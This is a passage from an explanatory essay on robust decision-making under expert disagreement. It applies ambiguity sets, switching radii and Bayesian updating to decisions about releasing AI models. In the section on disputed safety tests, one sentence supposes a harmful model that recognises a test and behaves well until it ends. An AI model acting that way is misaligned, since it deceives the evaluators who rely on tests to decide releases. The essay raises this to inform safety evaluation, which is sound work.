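A divergence ball contains every Q whose divergence from the reference is at most the radius r. The chi-squared ball has a simple worst case, which follows from a formula that Kuhn and colleagues prove. As long as r is small enough that no probability becomes negative,

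worst-case expected loss = expected loss under P + √r × standard deviation of the loss under P

It resembles the formula for weight sets centred on equal weights, but uses the spread of losses across outcomes instead of the spread across experts. The standard deviation of losses is about 99 for A and 39 for B, so with r = 0.02 the worst cases are 30.3 for A and 22.1 for B.

Both balls have a serious weakness. If the reference gives an outcome zero probability, so does every distribution in the ball, whatever its radius. Suppose the developer has a record of 50 comparable releases, none of which caused serious harm, and uses the observed frequency of zero as its reference. A Kullback–Leibler ball around it contains only p = 0.

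Reversing the roles of P and Q in the divergence solves this problem. Kuhn and colleagues call the result a likelihood ambiguity set because, with finitely many outcomes, it contains every distribution that gives the observed data at least a chosen minimum probability. If the developer keeps every p that gives 50 harmless releases at least a 5% chance, the set runs from 0 to 5.8%. Divergence balls mostly suit references that come from data. The usual version is risky around a panel's answers if any expert's small probability has been rounded to zero.

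Unlike these divergences, a *Wasserstein distance* depends on how similar the outcomes are. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand, and the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. In the simplest version, the work of moving a grain is its weight times the distance it travels. Total variation is the special case where all outcomes are equally far apart.

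A Wasserstein ball therefore suits outcomes on a scale, where if an expert wrongly predicts $2 billion of damage, the true figure is more likely to be $3 billion than $300 billion. The developer has to set the distances between outcomes, and these can determine which action it chooses. Suppose moderate harm is 1 unit from no harm, catastrophe is 10 units from no harm, and the radius is 0.1. The worst case for A moves about 1.1 percentage points of probability from moderate harm to catastrophe, for an expected loss of 27.2. The worst case for B moves 10 percentage points from no harm to moderate harm, for an expected loss of 26.0, so the developer chooses B. But if catastrophe is 20 units from no harm, the worst-case loss for A falls to 21.5 while the one for B stays at 26.0, and the developer chooses A. It is hard to see how an expert could settle whether catastrophe is 10 or 20 times as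 far from no harm as moderate harm is.

| Ambiguity set | Answers it suits | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability intervals | A range for each outcome | 22.9 | 28.4 | A |
| Contamination, ε = 0.02 | One distribution that may have missed something | 36.0 | 22.2 | B |
| Trimming, ε = 0.02 | One distribution that is partly spurious | 16.5 | 16.7 | A |
| Total variation, ε = 0.02 | One distribution with some probability in the wrong place | 36.2 | 22.4 | B |
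| Chi-squared, r = 0.02 | Frequencies from a long record | 30.3 | 22.1 | B |
| Kullback–Leibler, r = 0.01 | Frequencies from a long record | 33.2 | 22.7 | B |
| Wasserstein, r = 0.1, catastrophe 10 units away | One distribution on a scale | 27.2 | 26.0 | B |
| Wasserstein, r = 0.1, catastrophe 20 units away | One distribution on a scale | 21.5 | 26.0 | A |

The two measures almost tie under the reference distribution, so this example exaggerates how easily the shape of the set changes the choice. If A had been well ahead under that distribution, some of these sets would have been too small to reverse the ranking.

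The same radius also means different things for different shapes, so it is hard to interpret unless the developer names the shape. In the release example, where the panel's average is 5.62%, the top of the range reaches the 10% threshold for holding back at a radius of about 0.015 for Kullback–Leibler, 0.036 for chi-squared and 0.044 for total variation, or at an ε of about 0.046 for contamination and 0.44 for trimming.

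### Why corner points are enough

If the ambiguity set is the convex hull of the experts' distributions, the developer can find an action's worst case by calculating its expected loss under each expert's distribution and taking the highest. Every distribution in the hull is a weighted average of the experts' distributions, so its expected loss is the same weighted average of their expected losses and can't exceed the highest of them. With 200 experts, this takes 200 calculations per action, even though the hull contains infinitely many distributions.

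The same argument works for any set with flat sides, such as one defined by probability intervals, because every distribution in the set is a weighted average of its corner points. It also works for regret. But a set defined by intervals on 20 outcomes can have well over a million corners.

When the set is defined only by intervals, the developer can find the worst case by giving every outcome its lowest allowed probability, then adding the remaining probability to the worst outcome until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on. With measure A, catastrophe gets 0.015, moderate harm gets 0.20, and no harm gets the rest. This method no longer works when the set also has limits on averages, so the general method is linear programming.

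### From two problems to one linear program

A *linear program* is a problem of minimising or maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves very large ones quickly. The worst-case rule doesn't start in this form, because it has a maximisation inside a minimisation. With finitely many outcomes, as Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it, the problem is

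minimise over actions a: maximum over all p in C of [sum over all outcomes k of p_k × loss_k(a)]

where p is the list of probabilities. A developer with three actions can solve the inner problem three times. If the action varies continuously, every small change to it can change the worst distribution, so that approach no longer works.

*Duality* replaces the inner maximisation with a minimisation that has the same value. For probability intervals with limits low_k and high_k, the new problem chooses a base amount t, a surcharge u_k and a rebate v_k for each outcome:

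minimise t + sum over k of (high_k × u_k − low_k × v_k)

subject to t + u_k − v_k ≥ loss_k(a) for every outcome k, with every u_k and v_k at least zero

Any t, u and v that satisfy the constraints give an upper limit on the worst case. For every p in the set,

sum of p_k × loss_k(a) ≤ sum of p_k × (t + u_k − v_k) ≤ t + sum of (high_k × u_k − low_k × v_k)

The first inequality uses the constraints. The second holds because the probabilities add up to one and lie between their limits. By linear programming theory, the lowest such upper bound equals the worst case.

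For measure A, the solution is a base of 5, a surcharge of 15 for moderate harm, a surcharge of 995 for catastrophe and no rebates:

5 + 0.20 × 15 + 0.015 × 995 ≈ 22.9

This matches the worst case found directly. The surcharges also show which of the experts' limits is most worth rechecking. Raising the upper limit for catastrophe by one percentage point would add 9.95 to the worst case for A, while the same change for moderate harm would add only 0.15.

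Now both problems are minimisations, so the developer can choose the action and the surcharges together. If the losses are linear in the action, the combined problem is one linear program. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, Luo and Mehrotra (2018) do this for sets that combine probability intervals with limits on averages, and for Wasserstein balls.

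The merged problem is even simpler for a convex hull. Take the two experts who gave 20% and 1%, and 5% and 2%, for moderate harm and catastrophe. Suppose the developer can use measure A for a share x of its deployments and measure B for the rest, with losses in proportion. The linear program is

minimise t

subject to t ≥ 26.95 − 9x (the expected loss according to the first expert)

t ≥ 15.65 + 10x (the expected loss according to the second expert)

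0 ≤ x ≤ 1

The solution is x ≈ 0.59, with a worst case of about 21.6, well below the 25.7 for A alone and the 27.0 for B alone. The experts fear different things, so splitting the deployments hedges against both. A developer who compared only A with B would miss this option. As with giving only some users access, though, the losses may not be proportional.

When the outcome can be any number, such as an amount of damage, the dual problem has one constraint for each of infinitely many outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for sets defined by moment constraints, the dual's optimal value is never below the true worst case, and that the two are equal under fairly mild conditions. An analyst who can't check those conditions can therefore still use the dual's value as a cautious estimate.

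Problems with infinitely many constraints can be solved for some loss functions. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, earlier exact methods for sets built from moments and regions mostly required the loss to be the maximum of several linear functions. Their own methods also handle many curved loss functions, though some cases need a slower search that splits the problem into pieces. For most AI decisions, a few levels of harm will probably be precise enough, and these methods are then unnecessary.

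### Sets that depend on the action

So far, the same ambiguity set has applied to every action. If safeguards also make harm less likely, the developer needs a separate set for each action and finds each action's worst case within that action's set.

With a short list of actions, this adds almost no work. Suppose the safeguards in the release example cut the probability of harm by 60%. For a release with safeguards, the range of 0.1% to 20% then becomes 0.04% to 8%. The worst-case expected loss is 10 + 300 × 0.08 = 34, so the developer releases with safeguards instead of holding back.

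The difficulty comes when the action varies continuously. In the dual problem, the surcharges multiply the limits of the set. If those limits depend on the action, the dual contains products of unknowns and is no longer linear. It usually isn't convex either, so a solution can be better than everything near it and still not be the best.

For example, suppose a developer chooses the share x of customers who get access to a model. Wider access raises the highest plausible probability of harm from 2% to 12% but also helps defenders, so the damage falls from 1000 to 200. Withholding the model from everyone would lose benefits worth 10.

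worst-case expected loss = (0.02 + 0.10x) × (1000 − 800x) + 10 × (1 − x)

The expression equals 30 with no access, 47 with access for half the customers and 24 with access for everyone. Software that starts at x = 0 and tries small changes will stop there, because each change makes the result worse, and it will miss the better solution of giving everyone access. If the highest probability were fixed at 12% whatever the developer did, the expression would be a straight line in x and the software would find the best answer immediately.

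Methods that guarantee the best solution take longer because they have to search the whole range. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, measured the extra time and the benefit on two business problems. In one, a seller sets prices and stock levels for several products, and the prices affect demand. In the other, a company chooses where to open facilities, and customers who live nearby buy more.

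Letting the set depend on the decision improved average results on new data by up to 11% in the pricing problem and 7% in the location problem. It also reduced the gap between predicted and actual cost by up to 65%. The calculations took 2 to 25 times as long for medium and large pricing problems and 2 to 12 times as long for the location problems.

These gains depend on knowing roughly how the decision changes the probabilities. A retailer can learn that from past sales, but an AI developer would have to ask experts for the probability of harm at every level of access. The developer could more realistically ask about a few levels, such as 1%, 10% and 100% of customers, and solve an ordinary linear program for each.

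## How far the best action depends on the set

When a developer builds an ambiguity set around a best guess, the *switching radius* is the size the set must reach before the worst-case rule gives a different action. If this radius is much larger than any error the developer thinks likely, the exact size of the set doesn't matter.

### Finding the switching radius

To find it, the developer writes each action's worst-case expected loss as a function of the radius and looks for the point where the two lowest are equal. In the release example, safeguards and holding back tie when the highest probability of harm in the set reaches 10%. The radii quoted in the previous section come from solving for this point, with the panel's average of 5.62% as the reference:

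contamination: (1 − ε) × 5.62% + ε × 100% = 10%, so ε ≈ 0.046

total variation: 5.62% + ε = 10%, so ε ≈ 0.044

trimming: 5.62% ÷ (1 − ε) = 10%, so ε ≈ 0.44

Kullback–Leibler: r = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.0562) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9438) ≈ 0.015

The trimming radius is about thirty times the Kullback–Leibler radius, but at these radii all four sets have the same highest probability and lead to the same choice. The radii differ because they measure different kinds of error.

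| Shape | Switching radius | What the developer would have to think possible |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.046 | A 4.6% chance that the average is worthless and harm is certain |
| Total variation | 0.044 | An average that is 4.4 percentage points too low |
| Trimming | 0.44 | An average in which 44% of the probability is spurious, all of it on "no serious harm" |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.015 | An error that would take about 200 comparable releases to detect |

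The last row follows from the definition of the divergence. If the true probability were 10%, each release would on average add 0.015 to the natural logarithm of the odds favouring 10% over 5.62%, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 200 releases.

The worst-case expected loss also grows at different rates for different kinds of set. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define an action's *worst-case sensitivity* as the rate at which this loss rises as the set starts to grow. For total variation, the sensitivity is the difference between the action's highest and lowest losses, and the worst case rises in proportion to the radius. For Kullback–Leibler and similar divergences, the sensitivity is the standard deviation of the loss, up to a constant factor, and the worst case rises with the square root of the radius.

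For releasing with safeguards, a radius of 0.01 adds 3 to the expected loss with total variation and about 10.6 with Kullback–Leibler. A radius of 0.0001 adds 0.03 with total variation and about 1 with Kullback–Leibler. So no constant factor converts one radius into the other.

When the worst case rises in a straight line, the switching radius has a simple formula:

switching radius = difference in expected loss under the reference ÷ difference in sensitivity

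For safeguards and holding back, with total variation, this is (40 − 26.86) ÷ 300, or 0.044. For measures A and B in the previous section, which almost tie under their reference distribution, it is 0.2 ÷ 700, or about 0.0003. The calculation therefore gives a regulator almost no reason to prefer A.

Gotoh and colleagues also use sensitivity to look for better options. In an inventory problem, they show that return contracts reduce a retailer's sensitivity to errors in the demand forecast. The developer could similarly reduce its sensitivity to errors in p with a plan for withdrawing the model quickly. Suppose the plan adds 10 to the upfront loss from safeguards and halves the damage from 300 to 150, for an expected loss of 20 + 150p. At p = 5.62% this is 28.4, slightly worse than safeguards alone. But the plan is better than holding back as long as p is below 13.3%, so the total variation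 switching radius rises from 0.044 to 0.077.

### Removing one expert at a time

The developer can also test the set by removing each expert in turn.

| Expert removed | Full range | Worst-case choice over the range | Average | Total variation switching radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% to 20% | Hold back | 5.62% | 0.044 |
| 1 (0.1%) | 1% to 20% | Hold back | 7.00% | 0.030 |
| 2 (1%) | 0.1% to 20% | Hold back | 6.78% | 0.032 |
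| 3 (2%) | 0.1% to 20% | Hold back | 6.53% | 0.035 |
| 4 (5%) | 0.1% to 20% | Hold back | 5.78% | 0.042 |
| 5 (20%) | 0.1% to 5% | Safeguards | 2.03% | 0.080 |

Only expert 5 affects the best action when the set is the full range of the experts' probabilities. When the set is a ball around their average, every expert has a small effect, and removing expert 5 nearly doubles the radius at which the best action changes.

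The test gives different results for other rules. Under minimax regret, the developer chooses safeguards when the whole panel is included, and removing expert 5 doesn't change that. But if the developer removes expert 1, the largest regret is exactly 30 for both safeguards and holding back, so the two tie. Expert 1's low answer is the main evidence that holding back could waste the model's benefits, and it affects the choice under minimax regret but not under the worst-case rule.

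On a large panel, removing one expert at a time can fail to reveal that the choice depends on a few experts. If 6 of 120 experts answer more than 10%, no single removal changes the worst-case choice over the full range, but removing all six does. The developer should therefore report the smallest number of experts whose removal would change the choice. This identifies the experts whose reasons most need examining, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

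### Smooth values and sudden switches

Mathematicians have worked out in detail what happens when the radius is small. Their results are clearest when the action can vary continuously, so suppose a developer chooses an amount of safety effort, a, and the loss is

loss = x ÷ a + a

where x is the severity of the harm and averages 100. The best effort is 10, with an expected loss of 20. A Wasserstein ball of radius δ can raise the average severity by at most δ, so the worst-case expected loss is (100 + δ) ÷ a + a.

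Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, prove a general formula for how fast the lowest worst-case loss rises as δ increases from zero. The rate is a kind of average of how steeply the loss changes with the outcome, calculated for the best action under the reference distribution. In this example the rate is 1/10, so a radius of 21 should raise the loss from 20 to about 22.1. The exact loss is 22, at an effort of 11.

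If the developer had kept the effort at 10, the worst-case loss would have been 22.1, so adjusting it reduced the loss by only 0.1. Bartl and colleagues prove that, in general, finding a new best action for a small radius brings no first-order gain over keeping the old one. They also derive the rate at which the best action changes, which in this example is 0.05 units of effort per unit of radius.

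The result for regret is similar. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) cites a finding by Fiechtner and Blanchet that, in a version of the problem that minimises regret, the first-order effect disappears for the action that is best on the observed data. In the effort example, reducing the radius from 21 to 2.1 reduces the largest regret for an effort of 10 by a factor of about a hundred, from about 0.12 to about 0.001.

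These theorems are reassuring for a developer who can adjust an action gradually, because a small error in the reference distribution then requires only a small change in the action. But the theorem about the best action assumes that any mixture of two actions is also available, which isn't true of a short list of separate options.

In the release example with total variation, the lowest worst-case loss changes continuously with the radius ε. It is 26.86 + 300ε up to a radius of 0.044 and 40 from there on. The best action, however, switches abruptly at that radius from releasing the model to withholding it. Because the best action is constant below 0.044, its response to a very small radius doesn't show that a switch is coming. To predict the switch, the developer has to compare the two actions' expected losses and sensitivities, as the formula for the switching radius does.

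At a switching radius, the two actions have the same worst-case loss, so the developer has no reason under the worst-case rule to prefer either. But the choice determines whether the public gets the model, and if the panel's average is correct, switching raises the expected loss from 26.86 to 40. A developer close to a switching radius should therefore treat the two actions as nearly tied under the rule and choose between them on other grounds.

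The optimal worst-case value has a kink at any radius where the best action switches. In the release example, the slope drops from 300 to 0 at that radius. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) proves that, for Wasserstein sets, the slope equals the Lagrange multiplier on the radius, which optimisation software usually reports with the solution. The multiplier plays the same role as the surcharges in the previous section. The theorem requires a unique best solution, so it does not apply at a switching radius, where there are two.

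### Setting the radius from data

With enough data, the developer can calculate a radius instead of choosing one, usually by making the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. Kuhn and colleagues explain that as the data accumulate, the reference distribution can approach the true one while the radius shrinks to zero, and the problem becomes an ordinary one of minimising expected loss.

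How quickly the radius shrinks depends on the statistical method. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, give a simple upper limit on an action's expected loss after m independent observations, which holds with confidence 1 − β:

upper limit = average observed loss + √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2m) × (highest loss − lowest loss)

Suppose the developer has a record of m comparable releases with safeguards, none of which caused serious harm. At 95% confidence, a simple upper limit on the expected loss from another such release is 10 + 300 × √(3 ÷ 2m). It takes 150 releases to bring this limit down to 40, where releasing with safeguards ties with holding back. If the only two outcomes are serious harm and no serious harm, an exact calculation shows that 29 releases are enough. Schuurmans and Patrinos note that the simple limit can be too cautious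 for small samples and prefer a sharper one.

They also propose changing the shape of the set. A ball excludes all distributions beyond a certain distance from its centre, including those under which a candidate action would do better. A *cost-aware* set excludes only the distributions under which the candidate's expected loss is above a chosen limit. It can contain a total variation ball and many other distributions without increasing the candidate's worst-case expected loss. The developer can then be more confident that the set contains the true distribution, or can lower the limit at the same level of confidence.

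The method needs a good candidate, and with a short list of actions it can give misleading comparisons. Suppose the developer builds a cost-aware set around measure A and sets the limit at 36.2, A's worst case in the earlier total variation ball. The set then includes a distribution that makes moderate harm certain, because A's loss from moderate harm is only 20, which is below the limit. B's loss from moderate harm is 100, so A has a much lower worst case. But if the developer builds the set around B, with B's worst case of 22.4 as the limit, A's worst case is about 64 and B looks better. With only two measures, calculating an upper limit for each one directly would be simpler and fairer.

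Gotoh and colleagues criticise standard confidence levels for a different reason. Analysts choose 95% without looking at the losses, so there is no reason to expect it to produce a good decision. One alternative is *cross-validation*, in which the analyst sets aside part of the data, makes the decision with several radii, and keeps the radius that performs best on the part set aside. But this judges the radius only by average loss, as Gotoh and colleagues point out, and someone might accept a slightly higher average in return for much less sensitivity. They suggest choosing the radius from a plot of average loss against sensitivity. In the release example, holding back adds 13.14 to the loss under the panel's average and removes a sensitivity of 300. Plain release is worse than safeguards on both measures.

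All of these calculations assume that past observations come from the same distribution as the next one. That assumption is doubtful for AI releases, since each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't. For a harm that has never happened, there is no sample. Expert opinions can't replace a sample, because five experts' answers aren't five draws from the true distribution.

### Setting the radius by judgement

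Without data, the developer has to choose the radius and should choose a version that people can argue about. Tsang and Shehadeh, in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, offer one that is fairly easy to understand. Their set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − θ) × reference distribution + θ × Q

where Q is any member of a larger ambiguity set. With θ = 0 the developer relies entirely on the best guess, and with θ = 1 it applies the worst-case rule to the whole of the larger set.

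If the reference is the panel's average and the larger set is the experts' full range, the highest probability of harm is 5.62% + θ × 14.38%, and the developer holds back once θ passes 0.30. Contamination is the special case where Q can be any distribution, and its switching value is 0.046. This value is lower because contamination also considers probabilities of harm far above any the experts gave.

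Tsang and Shehadeh prove that raising θ always enlarges the set if the larger set contains the reference distribution and every mixture of it with the set's other members. The larger set can be a union of several others, which helps if the developer can't decide between two shapes. They also prove that the lowest worst-case loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in θ. Under their conditions, the best actions also change continuously with θ. A choice among three separate options can't meet those conditions at a value of θ where the best option switches, because the developer has no intermediate options.

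Another approach, which Gotoh and colleagues mention in their review, is to set a target for the worst-case loss and use it to choose the radius. With a target of 35, the developer could release with safeguards and still meet the target for total variation errors up to 0.027. With a target of 40 or more, holding back meets the target at every radius, so the target no longer determines which radius to use.

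The developer can also avoid choosing a radius by calculating the switching radius and asking whether errors of that size are credible. With two states, this only means asking whether the probability of harm could be above 10%, so the radius adds nothing. The radius is useful when there are more outcomes, because the developer can then show the experts the worst distribution at the switching radius and ask whether any of them would defend it. If none would, the set probably has the wrong shape.

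### Losses without an upper limit

Contamination has a more basic problem when losses can be arbitrarily large, because its worst case includes ε times the highest possible loss. If the damage from an AI-designed computer worm has no upper limit, every way of releasing the model has an infinite worst case, even if ε is one in a million. The rule therefore rates a release with good safeguards the same as one with none.

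The simplest solution is to set a maximum loss, such as the value of everything the worm could destroy, but the decision then depends heavily on that number. Chen and colleagues instead use data to find a region that contains most outcomes, which they call the bulk. They split their observations in two. The first part determines the shape of the region, for example an ellipse around the average. The second part determines its size, so that it contains at least a share 1 − γ of the distribution with confidence 1 − δ. Contamination can then add probability only inside the bulk:

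worst-case expected loss = (1 − ε) × average loss inside the bulk + ε × highest loss inside the bulk

Suppose the bulk covers damage up to $10 billion, with an average of $0.5 billion, and ε is 0.05. The worst-case expected damage is then 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10, or about $0.98 billion.

A separate term covers outcomes outside the bulk. It requires some moment of the loss, such as its average square, to be finite. If the root mean square loss is $3 billion and 5% of the probability lies outside the bulk, this term is at most $3 billion × √0.05, or about $0.67 billion. The mathematical guarantee includes this term, but the decision rule minimises only the first part. Chen and colleagues say that training data alone generally can't determine the moment.

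The method did well on problems with plenty of data. In one test, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict house prices in the eastern half of California and tested it on the western fifth. The average error was 13% lower than with the best rival method, which used a Wasserstein ball. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the method gave the best trade-off between the average and the variance of costs when the test data contained unexpected surges in demand. Without the surges, its decisions could be too cautious if ε was large.

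This method would be much less useful for deciding on an unprecedented release. With γ and δ both at 0.05, the second part of the data alone must contain at least 738 independent observations, and Chen and colleagues put the overall requirement at around a thousand. ε can't be estimated from the training data, which come from before the contamination, so Chen and colleagues treat it as a budget for robustness and tune it by validation. The biggest drawback is that a catastrophe larger than anything on record would lie outside the bulk and so have no effect on the choice of action.

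### Harms that nobody has listed

The distributions in every set so far cover only outcomes that somebody has listed. Even contamination, which allows the most extreme probabilities, can assign them only to those outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the list itself is the main difficulty with advanced AI. They compare AI with drug regulation, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to test for it and what it costs. Nobody has a similar catalogue of the harms AI could cause.

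Carpenter and colleagues divide harmful events into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those known to God alone. An analyst who works only from records will underestimate the risk, because the worst event so far needn't be the worst possible. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the *Lucretius problem*, a term they take from Nassim Taleb.

Carpenter and colleagues propose moving events from the last group into the second by writing detailed stories about them. An agency writes a scenario, and insurance underwriters estimate its probability and the damage it would cause. The agency combines these estimates with what people have observed, publishes the result, and writes another scenario. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters.

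The US government already does something like this for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

Specific details make a scenario's losses easier to estimate but its probability harder to use. The chance of a bomb at that particular corner on that particular morning is almost zero. To add the scenario to an ambiguity set, an analyst would have to estimate the probability of all similar attacks, and the experts could disagree about which attacks are similar. Writing scenarios also can't show how many harms nobody has thought of. A long run of scenarios with nothing new might mean that the list is nearly complete or that the writers have run out of ideas.

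The developer could add an outcome called "something else" to the list. Suppose an unlisted harm has probability u and loss L if the developer releases with safeguards, and can't happen if the developer holds back. The added expected loss is u × (L − 10), and the developer holds back once this exceeds 13.14. That happens when L is above about 1,320 if u is 1%, or when u is above about 0.13% if L is 10,000. Adding this outcome makes the omission visible, but the decision then depends on u and L, and nobody has any evidence for either.

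### When the losses are as uncertain as the probabilities

Every switching radius in the release example depends on the losses as well as the probabilities. If the loss from holding back doubled to 80, the probability at which holding back ties with safeguards would rise from 10% to 23.3%, and the total variation switching radius would rise from 0.044 to 0.177. For the largest risks, the choice of losses can matter more than the experts' disagreement.

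Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much risk of human extinction an imaginary planner acting for all humanity would accept in return for AI that can do all economically valuable work. They compare a safe future in which the economy grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over and may immediately cause extinction. If humanity survives, growth is much faster. The highest acceptable risk is

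1 − (welfare without the AI ÷ welfare with the AI if humanity survives)

The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model also determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. With growth of 30% a year and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% when risk aversion is 1. The limit falls to about 0.28% when risk aversion is 1.5, and to about 0.001% when it is 2.

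Suppose the five experts' answers were probabilities of immediate extinction. With risk aversion of 1, all their answers fall below the limit, so every expert would favour building the AI, while with 2 every expert would oppose it. Their disagreement affects the decision only between these values. At 1.5, expert 1 would build it and the other four wouldn't. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1, based on estimates of how individuals behave, but they acknowledge that those estimates may be a poor guide to the risks humanity should take.

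The limits are so low when risk aversion is above 1 because welfare then has a ceiling, and in this model people are already close to it. The published results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has zero value. When risk aversion is 1.5, that puts welfare at more than 99% of its maximum, so even enormous growth could add very little. If current consumption were only 50 times the zero-value level, the same formula would give a limit of 8.8% instead of 0.28%. The assumed ratio deserves at least as much scrutiny as the experts' probabilities.

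Growiec and Prettner also ask what share of its consumption humanity should give up, every year and forever, to remove the risk completely. With risk aversion of 1 and the same growth and discount rates, their method reduces to

share of consumption = 1 − e^(−20.76 × probability of immediate extinction)

| Assumed probability | Share of yearly consumption |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 5% | 65% |
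| 10% | 87% |
| 20% | 98% |

The share rises fastest at low probabilities, so the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters more than the difference between 10% and 20%. Growiec and Prettner calculate a share of about 25% for a 1% risk of immediate extinction followed by a 1% risk of extinction after 50 years.

They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, since present spending is close to zero percent of global consumption. Within their model, that conclusion holds across the experts' whole range, because even the lowest answer justifies spending 2%. But these figures assume that the spending would remove the risk entirely. To choose a budget, a government would also need to know how much each additional billion reduces the probability of extinction, and experts could disagree about that at least as much as about the probability itself.

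## New evidence, staged release and regulation

A developer that holds a model back can test it and decide again. It then has to update a whole set of distributions, and a test result doesn't always make the set smaller.

### Updating each distribution separately

The usual method is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the ambiguity set and keep all the results. Suppose that a harmful model passes a safety test with probability 0.3 and a harmless one with probability 0.9. If the probability of harm was p before the test, it becomes

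after a pass: 0.3p ÷ (0.3p + 0.9(1 − p))

after a fail: 0.7p ÷ (0.7p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Expert | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.3% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 7.7% | 63.6% |

If the model passes the test, the range of probabilities falls from 0.1%–20% to about 0.03%–7.7%. The worst-case expected loss from releasing with safeguards falls from 70 to 33.1, below the 40 for holding back, so the developer releases with safeguards. If the model fails, the developer still holds back. Three passes on independent tests of this quality would lower the top of the range to 0.9%, which is low enough to release without safeguards. But tests of the same model often miss the same problems, so they are rarely independent.

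The developer can also work out the test's value beforehand. Releasing with safeguards after a pass and holding back after a fail has an expected loss of 13 + 108p, which is at most 34.6 over the range. Holding back without a test has a loss of 40. The test is therefore worth running if it adds no more than 5.4 to the loss.

This kind of updating never drops a distribution for predicting badly. Expert 5's probability implied a 22% chance of a fail and expert 1's implied about 10%, but after a fail both stay in the set and are treated equally. That seems right after one test, but less so after a long run of results that one expert thought very unlikely.

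### When experts dispute the test

Now suppose the experts agree that a harmless model passes with probability 0.9, but their estimates for a harmful one range from 0.3 to 1. The developer updates every value of p using every pass rate in that range. The probability of harm then ranges from about 0.03% to 21.7% after a pass, and from 0% to 63.6% after a fail. Both ranges are wider than the original one, so the developer will be less certain whatever the test shows.

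Statisticians call this *dilation*. It happens here because the experts disagree about the pass rate, which had no bearing on p before the test but is needed to interpret the result. If the model fails, someone who thinks harmful models always pass will take that as proof that the model is harmless, while someone who thinks they pass 30% of the time will take it as a serious warning.

The disputed range also has to include pass rates on both sides of 0.9. A harmful model might pass more often than a harmless one if, for example, it recognised the test and behaved well until it ended. If the experts could rule this out, a pass would never raise the highest probability of harm in their range. For a pass to change the worst-case choice, they would have to agree that a harmful model passes at most 40% of the time. Studying the test might therefore teach the developer more than running it.

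Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. If expert 5 had said 9.5% instead of 20%, the worst-case loss from releasing with safeguards would be 38.5, compared with 40 from holding back, so the developer would release. If it first ran the disputed test, the top of the range would become 10.4% after a pass and 42.4% after a fail, and it would hold back in either case. A developer who foresaw this would accept an extra loss of up to 1.5 to avoid a free safety test.

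Al-Najjar and Weinstein had this behaviour in mind when they objected that ambiguity aversion leads people to avoid information. A defender can reply that nobody has updated incorrectly. For any one value of p and any one pass rate, the updated probabilities average to the original p, as they should. Only the range across the experts has widened, because they disagree about what the result means.

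That reply justifies dilation as a description of the panel's views, but not a decision rule that makes a developer want to skip a safety test. A regulator would have good reason to require the test anyway.

The range may not widen after a pass if the developer keeps each expert's value of p together with that expert's pass rate. It should do the same with estimates of how well safeguards work. Suppose expert 5 puts p at 20% and the chance that a harmful model passes at 30%, while the other four think harmful models always pass. After a pass, expert 5's probability falls to 7.7% and expert 4's rises to only 5.5%, so the developer can release with safeguards.

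### Plans that the developer later abandons

With the 9.5% panel and the disputed test, the developer could plan in advance what to do after each result. It can choose any of the three actions after a pass and any of the three after a fail, so there are nine possible plans. Releasing with safeguards after either result has the lowest worst-case loss, 38.5. But once the developer sees the result, whether a pass or a fail, it recalculates and holds back. It therefore always abandons its plan, although it knew from the start that the test would give one of these two results.

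Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, give a version of this with Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Here the urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and the gambler thinks between 15 and 45 are blue. She prefers a bet on "blue or green", which has a known 2/3 chance of winning, to a bet on "red or green", which has a worst-case chance of 1/2. Then she hears that the ball drawn isn't green. Her worst-case chance of winning is now 1/3 with the first bet and 2/5 with the second, so she wants to switch. If she had heard that the ball was green, both bets would have won and she would have been indifferent. She therefore prefers the first bet before the news, even though afterwards she will either prefer the second or be indifferent.

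Epstein and Schneider prove when this can't happen. If a person follows the worst-case rule at every stage, her choices are *dynamically consistent* if and only if she updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and her set of distributions is *rectangular*. In the developer's case, the set is rectangular if combining the probability of a pass from one distribution in the set, the probabilities after a pass from another and the probabilities after a fail from a third always gives a distribution that is also in the set.

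Any set can be enlarged until it is rectangular. For the 9.5% panel, the worst combination is

0.843 × 10.4% + 0.157 × 42.4% ≈ 15.5%

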